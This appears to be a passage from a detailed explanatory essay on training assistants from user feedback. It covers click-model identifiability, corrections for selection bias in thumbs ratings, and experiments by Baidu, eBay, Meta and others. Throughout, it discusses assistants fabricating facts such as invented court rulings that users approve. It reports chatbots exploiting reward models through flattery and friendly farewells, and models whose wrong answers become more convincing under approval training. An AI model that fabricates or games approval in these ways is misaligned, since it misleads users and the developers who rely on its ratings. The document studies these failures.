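A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. If a search result always appears at rank 5 and 12% of searchers click on it, that could mean that 20% see it and 60% of those judge it relevant, or that 40% see it and 30% of those judge it relevant. Another billion searches with the result at that rank would not reveal which is true. Swaps help under the position-based model because they change a result's rank without changing the result.

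The million-answer log has the same problem. Users notice 5,000 of its 50,000 fabrications. If there were only 20,000 fabrications and users noticed a quarter of them, they would also notice 5,000. In the example, users rate unnoticed fabrications the same way they rate true answers, so the two logs would on average contain the same numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. But one assistant would have 45,000 unnoticed fabrications and the other 15,000. A developer could not distinguish the two assistants using ratings alone, no matter how long it collected them.

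A model that predicts clicks well may still be wrong about relevance. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, points out that the correct values for attention and relevance fit the clicks best, but that incorrect values may fit equally well. *CLAX* (2025) presents a library for fitting click models to very large logs, with sample code for a model covering 100 million pairs of searches and documents. Better software does not remove the difficulty, because the company still cannot observe most of the quantities in such models.

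Oosterhuis also found a limit to methods that correct clicks one by one, such as weighting and the affine correction. They can be unbiased only if the chance of a click rises linearly with relevance, because they assign one value to a click and another to a non-click at each rank, which makes their average estimate linear in the chance of a click. If the chance of a click is instead the square of relevance, results with relevance of 0%, 50% and 100% get clicked 0%, 25% and 100% of the time. Any correction that gets the first and last right will then estimate the middle result's relevance at 25% instead of 50%.

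The relationship between users' approval and the number of doubtful details in an answer could easily be nonlinear. Someone might forgive one doubtful detail in a long answer but reject all of it after finding two. A more flexible model could allow for this, but the developer would have to know the shape of the relationship, and cannot tell from ratings alone how many details in an answer are false.

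Relevance also differs from truth. Oosterhuis defines relevance as the probability that a user prefers an item, which is much closer to *S*, the user's satisfaction, than to *Y*, the absence of fabrication. A perfect click model for an assistant would therefore miss the same fabrications that perfect weights miss.

### The test on Baidu's logs

Until recently, researchers mostly tested these methods on simulated clicks generated from the same kind of model that the methods assume. Baidu then released data from 1.2 billion real search sessions, along with expert judgements of how relevant the results were for about 7,000 searches. In tests by the team that published the data, four correction methods did no better overall than ignoring the bias.

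Hager and colleagues suspected flaws in that comparison and repeated it more carefully. They trained their main models on about 1.8 million sessions, tested six correction methods, and scored the resulting rankings against the experts' grades. The score adds up the grades of the first ten results and gives more weight to those near the top. The next table shows one group of their models that all used the same text features.

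| Method | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) | Score on expert grades (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 6.69 |
| No correction | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Position-based model, fitted in one step | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| Position-based model, fitted in alternating steps | 0.215 | 7.66 |
| Word-matching formula, no clicks | – | 9.54 |

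Models with any of the three corrections predicted clicks better than the uncorrected model. On the expert grades, the model that used weighting did significantly worse than the uncorrected one, and the other two did slightly better, by margins that could be due to chance. Some corrections brought small but reliable gains in other groups of models, but the choice of text features and training objective mattered much more. When the team trained larger language models from scratch on the clicks, the best one used no correction.

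BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores how well the words in a document match those in the search, beat every model trained on clicks. It even beat models that used its score as an input, so training on clicks made the ranking worse by the experts' standard.

Hager and colleagues could rule out the simplest explanation, that Baidu's users pay no special attention to the top results, because four ways of estimating the effect of rank all showed a similarly strong bias. This agreement also makes it unlikely that the data were too uniform to separate attention from relevance. But the team corrected only for position, not for trust, which may matter as much on Baidu as on Gmail.

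The test may also have put the click-trained models at a disadvantage. They learned from results on Baidu's first page, whereas the experts also graded documents from much further down, many probably irrelevant. Word matching is good at weeding out documents on the wrong subject, which may explain part of BM25's lead. Only 13% of the searches the experts graded appeared in the training data. The results also come from a single search engine, and the successful live tests on Gmail and the scientific search engine show that corrections can help elsewhere. But those tests measured success by clicks, so they do not show whether experts would have preferred the new rankings.

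The last explanation Hager and colleagues consider is that searchers and experts want different things. In web search, the experts are not obviously right, because searchers know best what they are looking for. The tenant's question is different, because whether an appeal court ruled on repainting in 2014 does not depend on what the tenant hoped to find. If ratings conflict with a fact-checker's finding about that ruling, the developer should believe the fact-checker.

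## Attempts to correct assistant ratings for selection

A developer who has only a log of thumbs ratings cannot estimate how many satisfied users left no rating, because the counts don't contain enough information. A search company can get more information by experiment, moving a result to another rank and measuring how the clicks change.

### Two assistants with the same ratings

Suppose an assistant gets a thumbs-up on 0.5% of its answers and a thumbs-down on 0.2%. It might satisfy 95% of its users, if satisfied users rate about 0.53% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%. Or it might satisfy only 50%, if satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 0.4%. Both cases would produce the same counts over a million answers, 5,000 thumbs-ups and 2,000 thumbs-downs.

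Write *q* for the share of answers that satisfy the user, *r*₊ for the rating propensity of satisfied users and *r*₋ for that of dissatisfied ones. If users rate sincerely, the thumbs-up rate *u* and the thumbs-down rate *d* are

*u* = *q* × *r*₊
*d* = (1 − *q*) × *r*₋

The developer wants *q* but observes only *u* and *d*, which gives two equations with three unknowns (*q*, *r*₊ and *r*₋). Any *q* from 0.5% to 99.8% fits the example, with *r*₊ = *u*/*q* and *r*₋ = *d*/(1 − *q*). With more ratings, the developer could estimate *u* and *d* more precisely, but that range would not narrow. Splitting the log by topic doesn't help either, because each topic adds two counts and three unknowns.

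One further fact would be enough. If the developer knew *k*, the propensity of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied users, then

*q* = *ku* / (*ku* + *d*).

| *k* | Share of users satisfied |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 2.5 | 86% |
| 7.6 | 95% |

A developer who treats the share of thumbs-ups among ratings as the share of satisfied users implicitly assumes that *k* is 1. Inverse propensity weighting cannot estimate *k*, because it requires the propensities as inputs.

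### Filling the gap with assumptions

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco tried to replace the missing fact with an assumption about how people use the buttons. To test this on answers of known quality, they used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 had scored every answer from 1 to 10, and they counted scores of 7 or more as good. They grouped the prompts into 18 topics and dropped about half of the answers because their prompts fitted none. The true share of good answers was 62.5%.

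They then simulated users who rated good answers with a fixed probability in each topic, between 2% and 12%, and were up to ten times as likely to rate bad ones. These users rated 16.7% of the answers, far more than the 0.6% rated in Google's logs.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of thumbs-ups among ratings | 26% | – |
| Inverse propensity weighting by topic | 38% | – |
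| One propensity per topic, whatever the user thought | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Two propensities, the same in every topic | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| Two propensities per topic, vague assumptions | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Two propensities per topic, specific assumptions | 55% | 38% to 72% |

Inverse weighting did badly because it gave every rating in a topic the same weight, although annoyed users rated more often within each topic.

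Only the last method gave an interval that contained the true value. It did so in all 50 repetitions with new simulated users, but its intervals were typically 40 percentage points wide. The method with one propensity per topic gave intervals about 6 points wide, and none of the 50 contained the true value. The two methods predicted the observed ratings about equally well, so a developer could not have used fit to the log to choose between them.

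The specific assumptions can also make estimates less accurate. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, inverse weighting came within 0.2 points of the truth, while the method with specific assumptions was off by 12.5 points because it corrected for a bias that did not exist.

### Whether an operator could know the propensities

The assumptions are that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time (likely range 4% to 11%) and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate (likely range 1.4 to 4.6). Morandi and Viswanathan argue that an operator can set both numbers from a dashboard, without checking any answers.

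But a dashboard shows *u* and *d*, and converting them into propensities requires *q*, the number the operator is trying to find. The paper acknowledges this and proposes assuming that *q* is about 50%. The propensity of satisfied users is then 2*u*, and *k* is *d*/*u*. Putting that *k* back into the formula gives *q* = *d*/(*d* + *d*), which is 50% whatever the ratings were. In the opening example, the assumption gives propensities of 1% and 0.4%, which fit an assistant that satisfies half its users, even if the real one satisfies 95%.

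Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the conversion is not circular, because their likely ranges are wide enough to cover any plausible *q*, which they take to be between 30% and 70%. Wide ranges do let the method report other values of *q*, but within a single topic the ratings provide no evidence for one of those values over another. The width of the final interval therefore mostly reflects how unsure the operator was at the start.

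The experiment did not use the shortcut. Its 7% figure is the midpoint of the simulator's range of propensities and, according to the paper, was calibrated for that simulator. Simulated users gave a thumbs-up to about 4.4% of all answers, and dividing that by 7% gives roughly 62%, which is almost exactly correct. Assuming only that *k* is 2.5 would have given 47%, and the method's estimate was between the two, at 55%. The experiment therefore shows that the correction works reasonably well for an operator who already has a good estimate of one propensity.

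Real products may be very different from the simulator. Users of Google's coding assistant rated only 0.6% of answers, so if satisfied users rated 7% of the time, fewer than one answer in ten could have satisfied them. The paper does warn operators not to use its defaults blindly. It also cites industry surveys in which negative feedback is 1.5 to 6 times as common as positive, but thumbs-ups made up three-quarters of the ratings that Anthropic analysed from October 2024.

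The assumptions also don't fit the case that motivates the paper. *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025) begins with a deployed system whose quality appeared to be 34% but turned out to be 83%. These figures are the authors' own, and the paper is a defensive publication, which puts an idea on record so that nobody else can patent it. If annoyed users caused the whole gap, they must have been about 9.5 times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. With a *k* of 2.5, the correction would have raised the estimate only to 56%. Differences between topics may explain part of the gap, but 83% is also outside the range of 30% to 70% that the paper treats as plausible.

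An operator could measure the propensities by asking a random sample of users whether an answer satisfied them, then looking up which of them had pressed a button. That survey would also give *q* for the period it covered, but the propensities would be useful in later months, when the operator had only the ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan expect the propensities to carry over to new versions of a model as long as the buttons stay the same. They did not test this, and the propensities could change if a new version annoyed people in different ways, for example by making fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones.

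### Learning from copied answers

Some products don't record disapproval. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained on things users do anyway, such as copying an answer. Copying suggests that the user liked the answer, but a user who doesn't copy it may have disliked it or just had no need to copy it. People often copy factual answers into documents but seldom copy friendly chats, even ones they enjoyed.

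ImplicitRM assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act. This divides answers into four groups, only one of which is copied. One small neural network estimates *p*, the probability that the user likes the answer, and another estimates *t*, the probability that the user is inclined to act. For each uncopied answer, the method uses *p* and *t* to calculate the probability that it belongs to each of the other three groups. The last two columns of the table show these probabilities for two pairs of *p* and *t* values.

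| Group | Copied? | Probability if the answer was not copied | *p* = 80%, *t* = 50% | *p* = 50%, *t* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it, inclined to act | Yes | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Likes it, not inclined to act | No | *p*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *pt*) | 67% | 17% |
| Dislikes it, inclined to act | No | (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *pt*) | 17% | 67% |
| Dislikes it, not inclined to act | No | (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)/(1 − *pt*) | 17% | 17% |

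With the first pair of values, the reward model trains on each uncopied answer as 67% liked and 33% disliked, and on each copied answer as fully liked. The method then updates both networks, recalculates the groups and repeats.

Wang and colleagues prove that this training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would use if they knew every user's preference. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct, but the method calculates them from *p* and *t*, and the log gives only the product *pt*, which is how often people copy. With either pair of values in the table, users copy 40% of such answers, so the log can't be used to tell which pair is right.

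Further training would not show which pair is right, because it would leave either one unchanged. Suppose the networks start with *p* = 80% and *t* = 50%, and users do copy 40% of the answers. The copied answers all count as liked, and so do 67% of the other 60%, which adds up to 80% again. If the networks start with *p* = 50% and *t* = 80%, the same sum is 40% plus 17% of 60%, or 50%. The equations would also hold if the two networks swapped roles, so that the one meant to learn preference learned propensity.

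In practice, the networks' starting values and the patterns they learn most easily will determine which solution they reach. That solution may be good, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem shows that the method finds users' preferences if it has already done the difficult part, which is separating preference from propensity correctly.

### How ImplicitRM performed

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public collections, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. HelpSteer has ratings of helpfulness, and PKU-SafeRLHF has labels for how harmful each answer is. They converted the scores into "liked" and "disliked" and simulated the copying. The next table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true labels and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

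| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three, though some competitors had a smaller average error on the first two. The team also used the reward models to train assistants to refuse harmful requests. On one safety test, a small Qwen model scored 88% after training with ImplicitRM, 84% with the best competitor and 77% with the method that treats uncopied answers as disliked.

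The simulation left out the uneven copying that motivates the method, which made the task easier than in real use. According to the paper's appendix, the team hid liked answers at random to reach a chosen copying rate, so a liked answer about chemistry was as likely to produce a copy as a liked joke. When every liked answer has the same chance of being copied, even an uncorrected model should eventually rank answers correctly, although it would give every answer too low a score. The experiments show that ImplicitRM handles missing approval well, but they provide little evidence that it can distinguish an unpopular answer from one that people like but rarely copy.

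### When the feedback itself is wrong

The Cisco method and ImplicitRM both estimate opinions that users did not express, and both treat the feedback users gave as reliable. In the Cisco simulation, every rating matches the quality label, so simulated users may leave a fabrication unrated but are never fooled into giving it a thumbs-up. ImplicitRM treats copying an answer as a sign that the user liked it, and its paper leaves accidental clicks to future work.

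A tenant who copies an invented ruling into a letter to the landlord does so deliberately. The copy correctly records that the tenant likes the answer, and the reward model learns to score similar answers highly. Both methods therefore estimate *S*, the user's satisfaction, and even a perfect estimate of *S* would count unnoticed fabrications as good answers.

### Methods that allow for mistaken ratings

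Several newer methods allow for wrong feedback. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, combines propensity weights with a correction for errors in users' clicks and upvotes, and reports large gains on the same kind of safety tests. It defines an error as feedback that differs from the user's true preference. The tenant's approval of the invented ruling is correct by that definition, so the method is not designed to change it.

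Other methods look for ratings that disagree with the rest. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that can ignore a set share of the labels, choosing those that conflict most with the labels of similar answers. The team's software flagged between 1.4% and 48% of the labels in five public collections as possibly wrong. This approach makes sense for careless raters, but like the filter for trolls, it could discard the thumbs-down from the one tenant who looked up an invented ruling.

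*RE-PO* (2025) alternates between estimating how much to trust each recorded preference and training the assistant. In theory, it can recover how reliable each rater is, but only if the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its own probabilities are already right. If the model had learned from tenants who believed the ruling, *RE-PO* would probably rate the tenant who checked it as unreliable.

The method that comes closest to what a developer needs is described by Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*. It estimates two error rates for each kind of answer: μ, the chance that an answer deserving approval gets a negative rating, and ν, the chance that an answer deserving disapproval gets a positive one. It then corrects each rating *r*, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, to

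(*r* − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

This is the same arithmetic as the affine correction for trust in search results, except that the error rates can differ from answer to answer. Letting them differ improved the results in tests with simulated errors. On HelpSteer, the full method reached an R² of 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a version that assumed a single error rate and −0.19 for a model trained directly on the faulty ratings.

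The paper states that noisy feedback alone is generally not enough to determine the two error rates. The team therefore set aside 5% of the training data, with correct labels, to estimate the rates for answers with similar wording. In the experiments, these labels recorded helpfulness, overall quality or harm, but a developer could use fact-checked labels instead. μ would then be the share of true answers that users mark down, and ν the share of fabrications they approve.

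The correction would then work best where users already notice fabrications. Where they approve fabrications as often as true answers, μ and ν add up to 1, and the correction fails for the same reason as the one for Alzheimer's diagnoses. Users may even prefer fabrications. They might approve 80% of helpful invented rulings but only 50% of honest reports of finding none. The two rates would then add up to 1.3, which violates the method's assumption that they total less than 1 for every answer.

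The checked sample would also have to include more than 5% of the rated answers. The earlier log of a million answers contained 7,165 ratings, so checking 5% would mean looking up about 360 answers. Roughly 26 of those would contain fabrications, and users would have noticed about 10 of them. Spread over code, law, medicine and other subjects, 26 cases are too few to show how often users approve each kind of fabrication.

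## What a reward model learns from thumbs ratings

After correcting the ratings as well as it can, a developer can train a reward model on them. What the model learns about fabrications depends on how the developer labels the answers and which features of an answer the model can link to a thumbs-down.

### From a rating to a label

Write *p* for the reward model's estimate of the chance of a thumbs-up. Training reduces the *binary loss*, which for a single rating is

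loss = −[*F* log *p* + (1 − *F*) log(1 − *p*)].

*F* is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, so one of the two terms is always zero. If the model predicts a 70% chance of a thumbs-up, the loss is 0.36 after a thumbs-up and 1.20 after a thumbs-down. If users approve 70 out of 100 similar answers, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly 70%. A model that minimises this loss therefore predicts approval accurately, including users' approval of false answers.

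Unrated answers have no *F*, so the developer must either leave them out or give them a label. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta labeled them when it trained models on user reactions to a social chatbot. For the thumbs-up model, the label was 1 if the user gave a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise, so an ignored answer got the same label as a disliked one.

Counting unrated answers as negative can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, users were satisfied with 60% of an assistant's answers about code and rated 2% of them, while they were satisfied with 90% of its answers about law and rated 0.5%. If the developer leaves out unrated answers, the reward model learns the correct approval rates of 60% and 90%. If they count as negative, the model learns 1.2% for code and 0.45% for law, so the code answers look almost three times as good. Treating silence as dislike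 also did badly in Wang and colleagues' tests on copied answers. Leaving out unrated answers is safer, but the result is still biased if annoyed users rate more often than contented ones.

A developer could instead train a model to predict thumbs-downs, counting all answers without one as 0. In the million-answer example, users gave a thumbs-down to 4% of the fabrications they noticed and 0.2% of other answers, so this model could learn a twentyfold difference. Meta tried a thumbs-down model but kept only the models that predicted a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the chat.

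### Training on thumbs without a reward model

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, showed that a developer can also skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on single good or bad labels. For each labelled answer, their method calculates *r*, the logarithm of how many times more likely the assistant has become to give that answer since training began. It compares *r* with a baseline *z*, which reflects how far the assistant's answers have shifted in general:

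value of a good answer = λ₊ σ(β(*r* − *z*))
value of a bad answer = λ₋ σ(β(*z* − *r*))

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, β controls how soon further change stops affecting the value, and the two λs are weights. Training increases the total value, so good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely.

The weights compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. The million-answer log has 4,975 thumbs-ups and 2,190 thumbs-downs, so each thumbs-down would count roughly 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as a thumbs-up. But 1,900 of those thumbs-downs were on true answers, and the extra weight would apply to them too.

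KTO matched or beat DPO, a common method for learning from pairs of compared answers, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test it still beat DPO with 90% of the good answers discarded. Most of the data came from comparisons split into one good and one bad answer, so these results provide little evidence about ratings from a live product.

In KTO, σ flattens at both ends, so an answer whose *r* is far from the baseline has almost no effect on training. This protects the assistant from mislabelled examples, but as the paper acknowledges, it can also discard examples that are hard to learn but necessary. Like the filter for trolls, it could discount the thumbs-down from the one tenant who looked up a ruling the assistant had invented. If training on other tenants' approval has made such answers so much more likely that β(*r* − *z*) reaches 4, that thumbs-down has about one-fourteenth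 of the effect it would have at the baseline.

### The credit problem

Suppose an assistant answers a tenant's question about deposits in 300 words, of which 288 are correct and 12 name an invented ruling. The tenant looks up the ruling and gives a thumbs-down. The label applies to the whole answer, so the reward model gets no direct information about which 12 words were wrong. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in translation, where a single reward for a sentence gives every word equal credit or blame.

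In principle, many ratings can solve this. Correct advice about deposits also appears in answers that users liked, so its effect averages out, and the reward model learns to give lower scores to whatever appears mainly in disliked answers. But it can only do this for features it can detect. In the next example, users notice half of the invented rulings and give a thumbs-down to every answer in which they notice one. They also give a thumbs-down to 20% of all other rated answers.

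| Rated legal answers | Number | Thumbs-downs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ruling cited | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Real ruling cited | 540 | 108 | 20% |
| Invented ruling cited | 60 | 36 | 60% |

A reward model that could distinguish real rulings from invented ones would learn to score answers that cite invented ones far lower. A model that could detect only whether an answer cites a ruling would learn to score all answers with citations slightly lower, because 24% of them (144 of 600) received a thumbs-down, compared with 20% of other answers. Training the assistant on those scores would push it to cite fewer rulings, even though 90% of the rulings it cited were real.

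More precise feedback would help. *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov, 2018) proposed asking users to highlight a correct part of a translation, and tested the idea with simulated users. A tenant could similarly highlight the ruling that does not exist. This would show the developer where the fabrication is, but only if the tenant notices it.

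### What happened when developers trained on feedback

eBay tried to learn from ratings in 2018, with discouraging results. It had translated product titles from English into Spanish, and shoppers could rate each translation from one to five stars. Kreutzer and colleagues collected ratings of 69,412 titles and had three bilingual experts rate 1,000 of them again. The experts' average ratings had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). The experts hardly agreed with one another either, so the task itself was difficult. Three other annotators looked at 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and agreed with 42%, mostly the high ones. Some shoppers may have been rating the photograph, the product or the purchase.

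The team then trained the translation system on the star ratings, but its translations did not improve. Training on randomly shuffled ratings produced equally good translations. A reward model trained on the star ratings predicted that shoppers would prefer the new translations, but it greatly overrated translations with serious mistakes.

Choosing training examples by their star ratings worked barely better than choosing them at random. When the team trained the system to imitate five-star translations, its score for overlap with human translations rose from 28.4 to 34.4. Training on a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.2, so nearly all of the gain came from practice with product titles.

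Shoppers' searches were more useful. The team gathered 164,065 cases in which a shopper typed a Spanish query and clicked on a translated title, and rewarded each word of the translation that matched the query. Training with this reward raised a measure of how well translations matched shoppers' own words from 46 to 68, while training on the same titles without it raised the measure to 63. The queries worked because they contained the right answer. A shopper who types "candado" for a bicycle lock has supplied the word the translation should use, and the reward applies to that word alone. The tenant's question doesn't indicate whether a ruling exists.

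Meta's thumbs ratings were more useful. For BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3, its researchers trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs ratings and left out unrated messages. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* reports that the model agreed with paid reviewers on 80.7% of test messages. Removing ratings from unreliable users raised this to 82.0%, but a model trained on only 22,928 labels from the reviewers reached 88.8%. That comparison favours the reviewers' labels, since the reviewers also labelled the test messages. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because the reviewers considered 83% of the chatbot's messages good and a model that approved everything would often be right.

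The ratings were noisy but informative. Reviewers approved 90% of the messages that users had liked and 83% of those without a rating. They approved 38% to 71% of disliked messages, depending on the user's reason, including 53% of those called nonsensical.

Training a small version of the chatbot directly on the thumbs ratings did not significantly improve it. It improved when the team used the reward model to label all of the chatbot's logged messages, including the unrated ones, and trained on those labels. This supports the idea that a reward model can make a few ratings more useful by extending them to unrated messages. The best results came from a reward model that had also learned from the reviewers' labels and from safety data. With that model and three rounds of training, the share of the full-size chatbot's messages that reviewers considered good rose from 85.3% to 94.4%.

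These numbers do not measure truthfulness. The reviewers' reported reasons for rejecting a message included that it was off topic, repeated itself or ignored the user, but there was no separate category for false statements. User complaints that messages were nonsensical rose slightly, from 0.38% to 0.52%, although that comparison is based on few ratings.

Written complaints contain more information than a thumbs rating, so they might teach a model more. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested this on public chat logs, using GPT-4o-mini to find messages in which users reacted to an answer. The detector was unreliable. In hand-labelled conversations, it found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

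The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, in several ways. One method used KTO to encourage answers that users had praised and discourage those they had criticised. The others trained the models to imitate new answers written by GPT-4o-mini, which was sometimes given the user's complaint. The next table shows the results for WildChat, one of the two chat collections. MT-Bench has 80 mostly short questions, and WildBench has longer tasks taken from real use.

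| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers, KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random answers, rewritten | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

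Praise and criticism alone helped Mistral but did little for Vicuna. Using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench, but on WildBench both models did better when they imitated rewritten answers to random questions. The researchers suggest that learning to guess what users want but don't say may make a model worse at following clear instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers on both tests for general quality, so a model's scores could have improved without the model fabricating any less.

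### Four faults in models of user approval

Meta's experience with its social chatbot helps explain why ratings mislead reward models. The chatbot lets people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger talk to invented characters. Nie and colleagues trained its main reward model on comparisons by paid annotators, and trained separate models to predict user reactions, including thumbs and Loves. In a small study, the thumbs-up model ranked versions of the chatbot largely as the main reward model did. The team still judged the user-reaction models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because they had four faults that a chatbot could exploit.

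Meta calls one of them *delayed feedback*. When the chatbot asked a clarifying question, users seldom gave it a thumbs-up and instead waited for a concrete answer. The thumbs-up model therefore favoured long answers over questions. An honest assistant might ask the tenant which country the flat is in before discussing the law. That question would probably go unrated, which counts as a failure under Meta's labelling. An invented ruling in the next message could still get a thumbs-up.

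*Ending bias* has a similar cause. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where the chatbot was often thanking or flattering them. If the assistant invents a ruling in its second message and wishes the tenant luck in its sixth, the tenant may give a thumbs-up only to the sixth. The reward model then learns to score friendly farewells highly, and the fabrication goes unrated.

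The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied between tasks, such as romantic role-play and generating images. A reward model can predict ratings fairly well by recognising the task, without judging the answer's quality. If users approve 90% of legal answers, a model that scores every legal answer at 90% will look accurate. But it will give the same score to an answer that cites a real ruling, one that cites an invented ruling, and one that admits the assistant found nothing. Reinforcement learning on these scores would not favour the honest answers over the invented one.

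The remaining fault is *confounding context*. Meta's models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest answer. If a tenant has been thanking the assistant all along, the model may predict a thumbs-up for the next answer, even if it is fabricated. It may also give a low score to an honest correction because another tenant has just complained about an invented ruling.

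Meta still uses the signal when it builds training examples. The chatbot writes several candidate answers, and Meta picks the best with reward models, using predicted user reactions as part of the ranking. This limits the damage, because the thumbs-up model can influence only the choice among answers the chatbot has already written. It could still lead Meta to choose one with an invented ruling.

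Meta was studying a social chatbot and trying to increase engagement, so some of its findings may not apply to an assistant that answers legal questions. For example, in one of Meta's tests, labels from single annotators trained reward models about as well as labels that three annotators agreed on, but Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. The habits behind delayed feedback and ending bias do seem likely to apply, since people asking for facts also wait for a concrete answer and say goodbye.

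### Learning about unnoticed fabrications from noticed ones

There is nevertheless a good argument that thumbs ratings could reduce fabrications that users never notice. An invented function, a dead link and a made-up vitamin study may share a feature, such as a precise claim with no support. Users rate the function and the link thumbs-down because they can test them. If the reward model learns to give unsupported precise claims low scores in general, it will also give the vitamin study a low score, even though no user objected to it.

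A reward model might even detect something closer to falsehood. Developers usually build reward models from language models, which have learned many facts. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, language models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than people could. Thumbs-down ratings on fabrications that users notice might train a reward model to use this knowledge.

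For this to work, the shared trait must be detectable and reasonably rare in true answers. Rarity matters a lot in the million-answer example, where users noticed 10% of the 50,000 fabrications. Suppose every fabrication has the trait and the reward model can detect only that trait. It would then score answers without the trait at 71%.

| Share of true answers with the trait | Score for answers with the trait | Penalty for the trait |
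|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 28 points |
| 5% | 55% | 17 points |
| 20% | 64% | 8 points |
| 50% | 68% | 4 points |

In the first three rows, the penalty is substantial, and it applies equally to the 45,000 unnoticed fabrications and the noticed ones. A developer could get this benefit without correcting for missing ratings. But true answers with the trait receive the same penalty, so an assistant trained on these scores would also give fewer correct, precise answers.

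The calculation assumes that the reward model cannot distinguish one subject from another. A more capable model could penalise unsupported precision only in code, where users notice it, and score invented medical details as highly as true ones. It would then predict users' ratings more accurately. Under the binary loss, giving a low score to a fabrication that users like is an error, and more ratings will tend to correct it. The argument therefore holds only if the reward model applies a general rule even where the ratings contradict it.

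*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that user reactions can teach a model about more than taste. Peng and colleagues had a language model classify users' follow-up messages in WildChat by how satisfied the user seemed, then trained a reward model on 186,000 of the classified examples. They tested it on RM-Bench Hard, which checks whether a reward model picks the better answer despite distractions such as length and style. It was right 69.7% of the time. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%, and three scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The new model also came first on a test of objective correctness, though by a smaller margin. Peng and colleagues suggest that users in real conversations object to long answers that are wrong.

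That result is encouraging, but it does not show that training on errors users noticed helped the reward model detect errors they missed. The tests included mathematics and code, where users often find mistakes. The new model was also built on Qwen3, a more recent language model than those its competitors used, so some of its advantage may have come from better prior knowledge.

In the same project, some users had complained when the assistant rightly refused a harmful request. The team relabelled 572 of these complaints, about 0.3% of the data. When it trained a smaller model without that correction, the model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. A few hundred labels can evidently change how a reward model scores a whole class of answers, so a few hundred thumbs-down ratings on fabrications that users noticed might do so too. But the effect of unjustified complaints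 generalizes just as easily. If tenants regularly mark down "I found no ruling on this point", the reward model could learn to give low scores to admissions of ignorance on every subject.

The shared trait may also disappear during training. When Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, their wrong answers became more convincing. An assistant penalised for unsupported claims could start inventing support for them.

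### An experiment on held-out fabrications

A developer could test the argument using questions whose answers fact-checkers have established. It would train a reward model only on thumbs ratings of answers that users can check, such as those about code or links, then test the model on subjects where users rarely notice fabrications, such as medicine and history. Each test item would pair two equally long, confident and precise answers to the same question, one true and one with an invented detail. The developer would measure how often the true answer gets the higher score. With 1,000 pairs, a result of 55% would be more than three standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

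Because the underlying language model may already have learned some of the facts, the developer should train a second reward model on the same answers with the ratings shuffled, much as eBay did. Only the difference between the two reward models would be due to the ratings. A third, trained on fact-checked labels for the same answers about code and links, would show how much there is to learn from those subjects.

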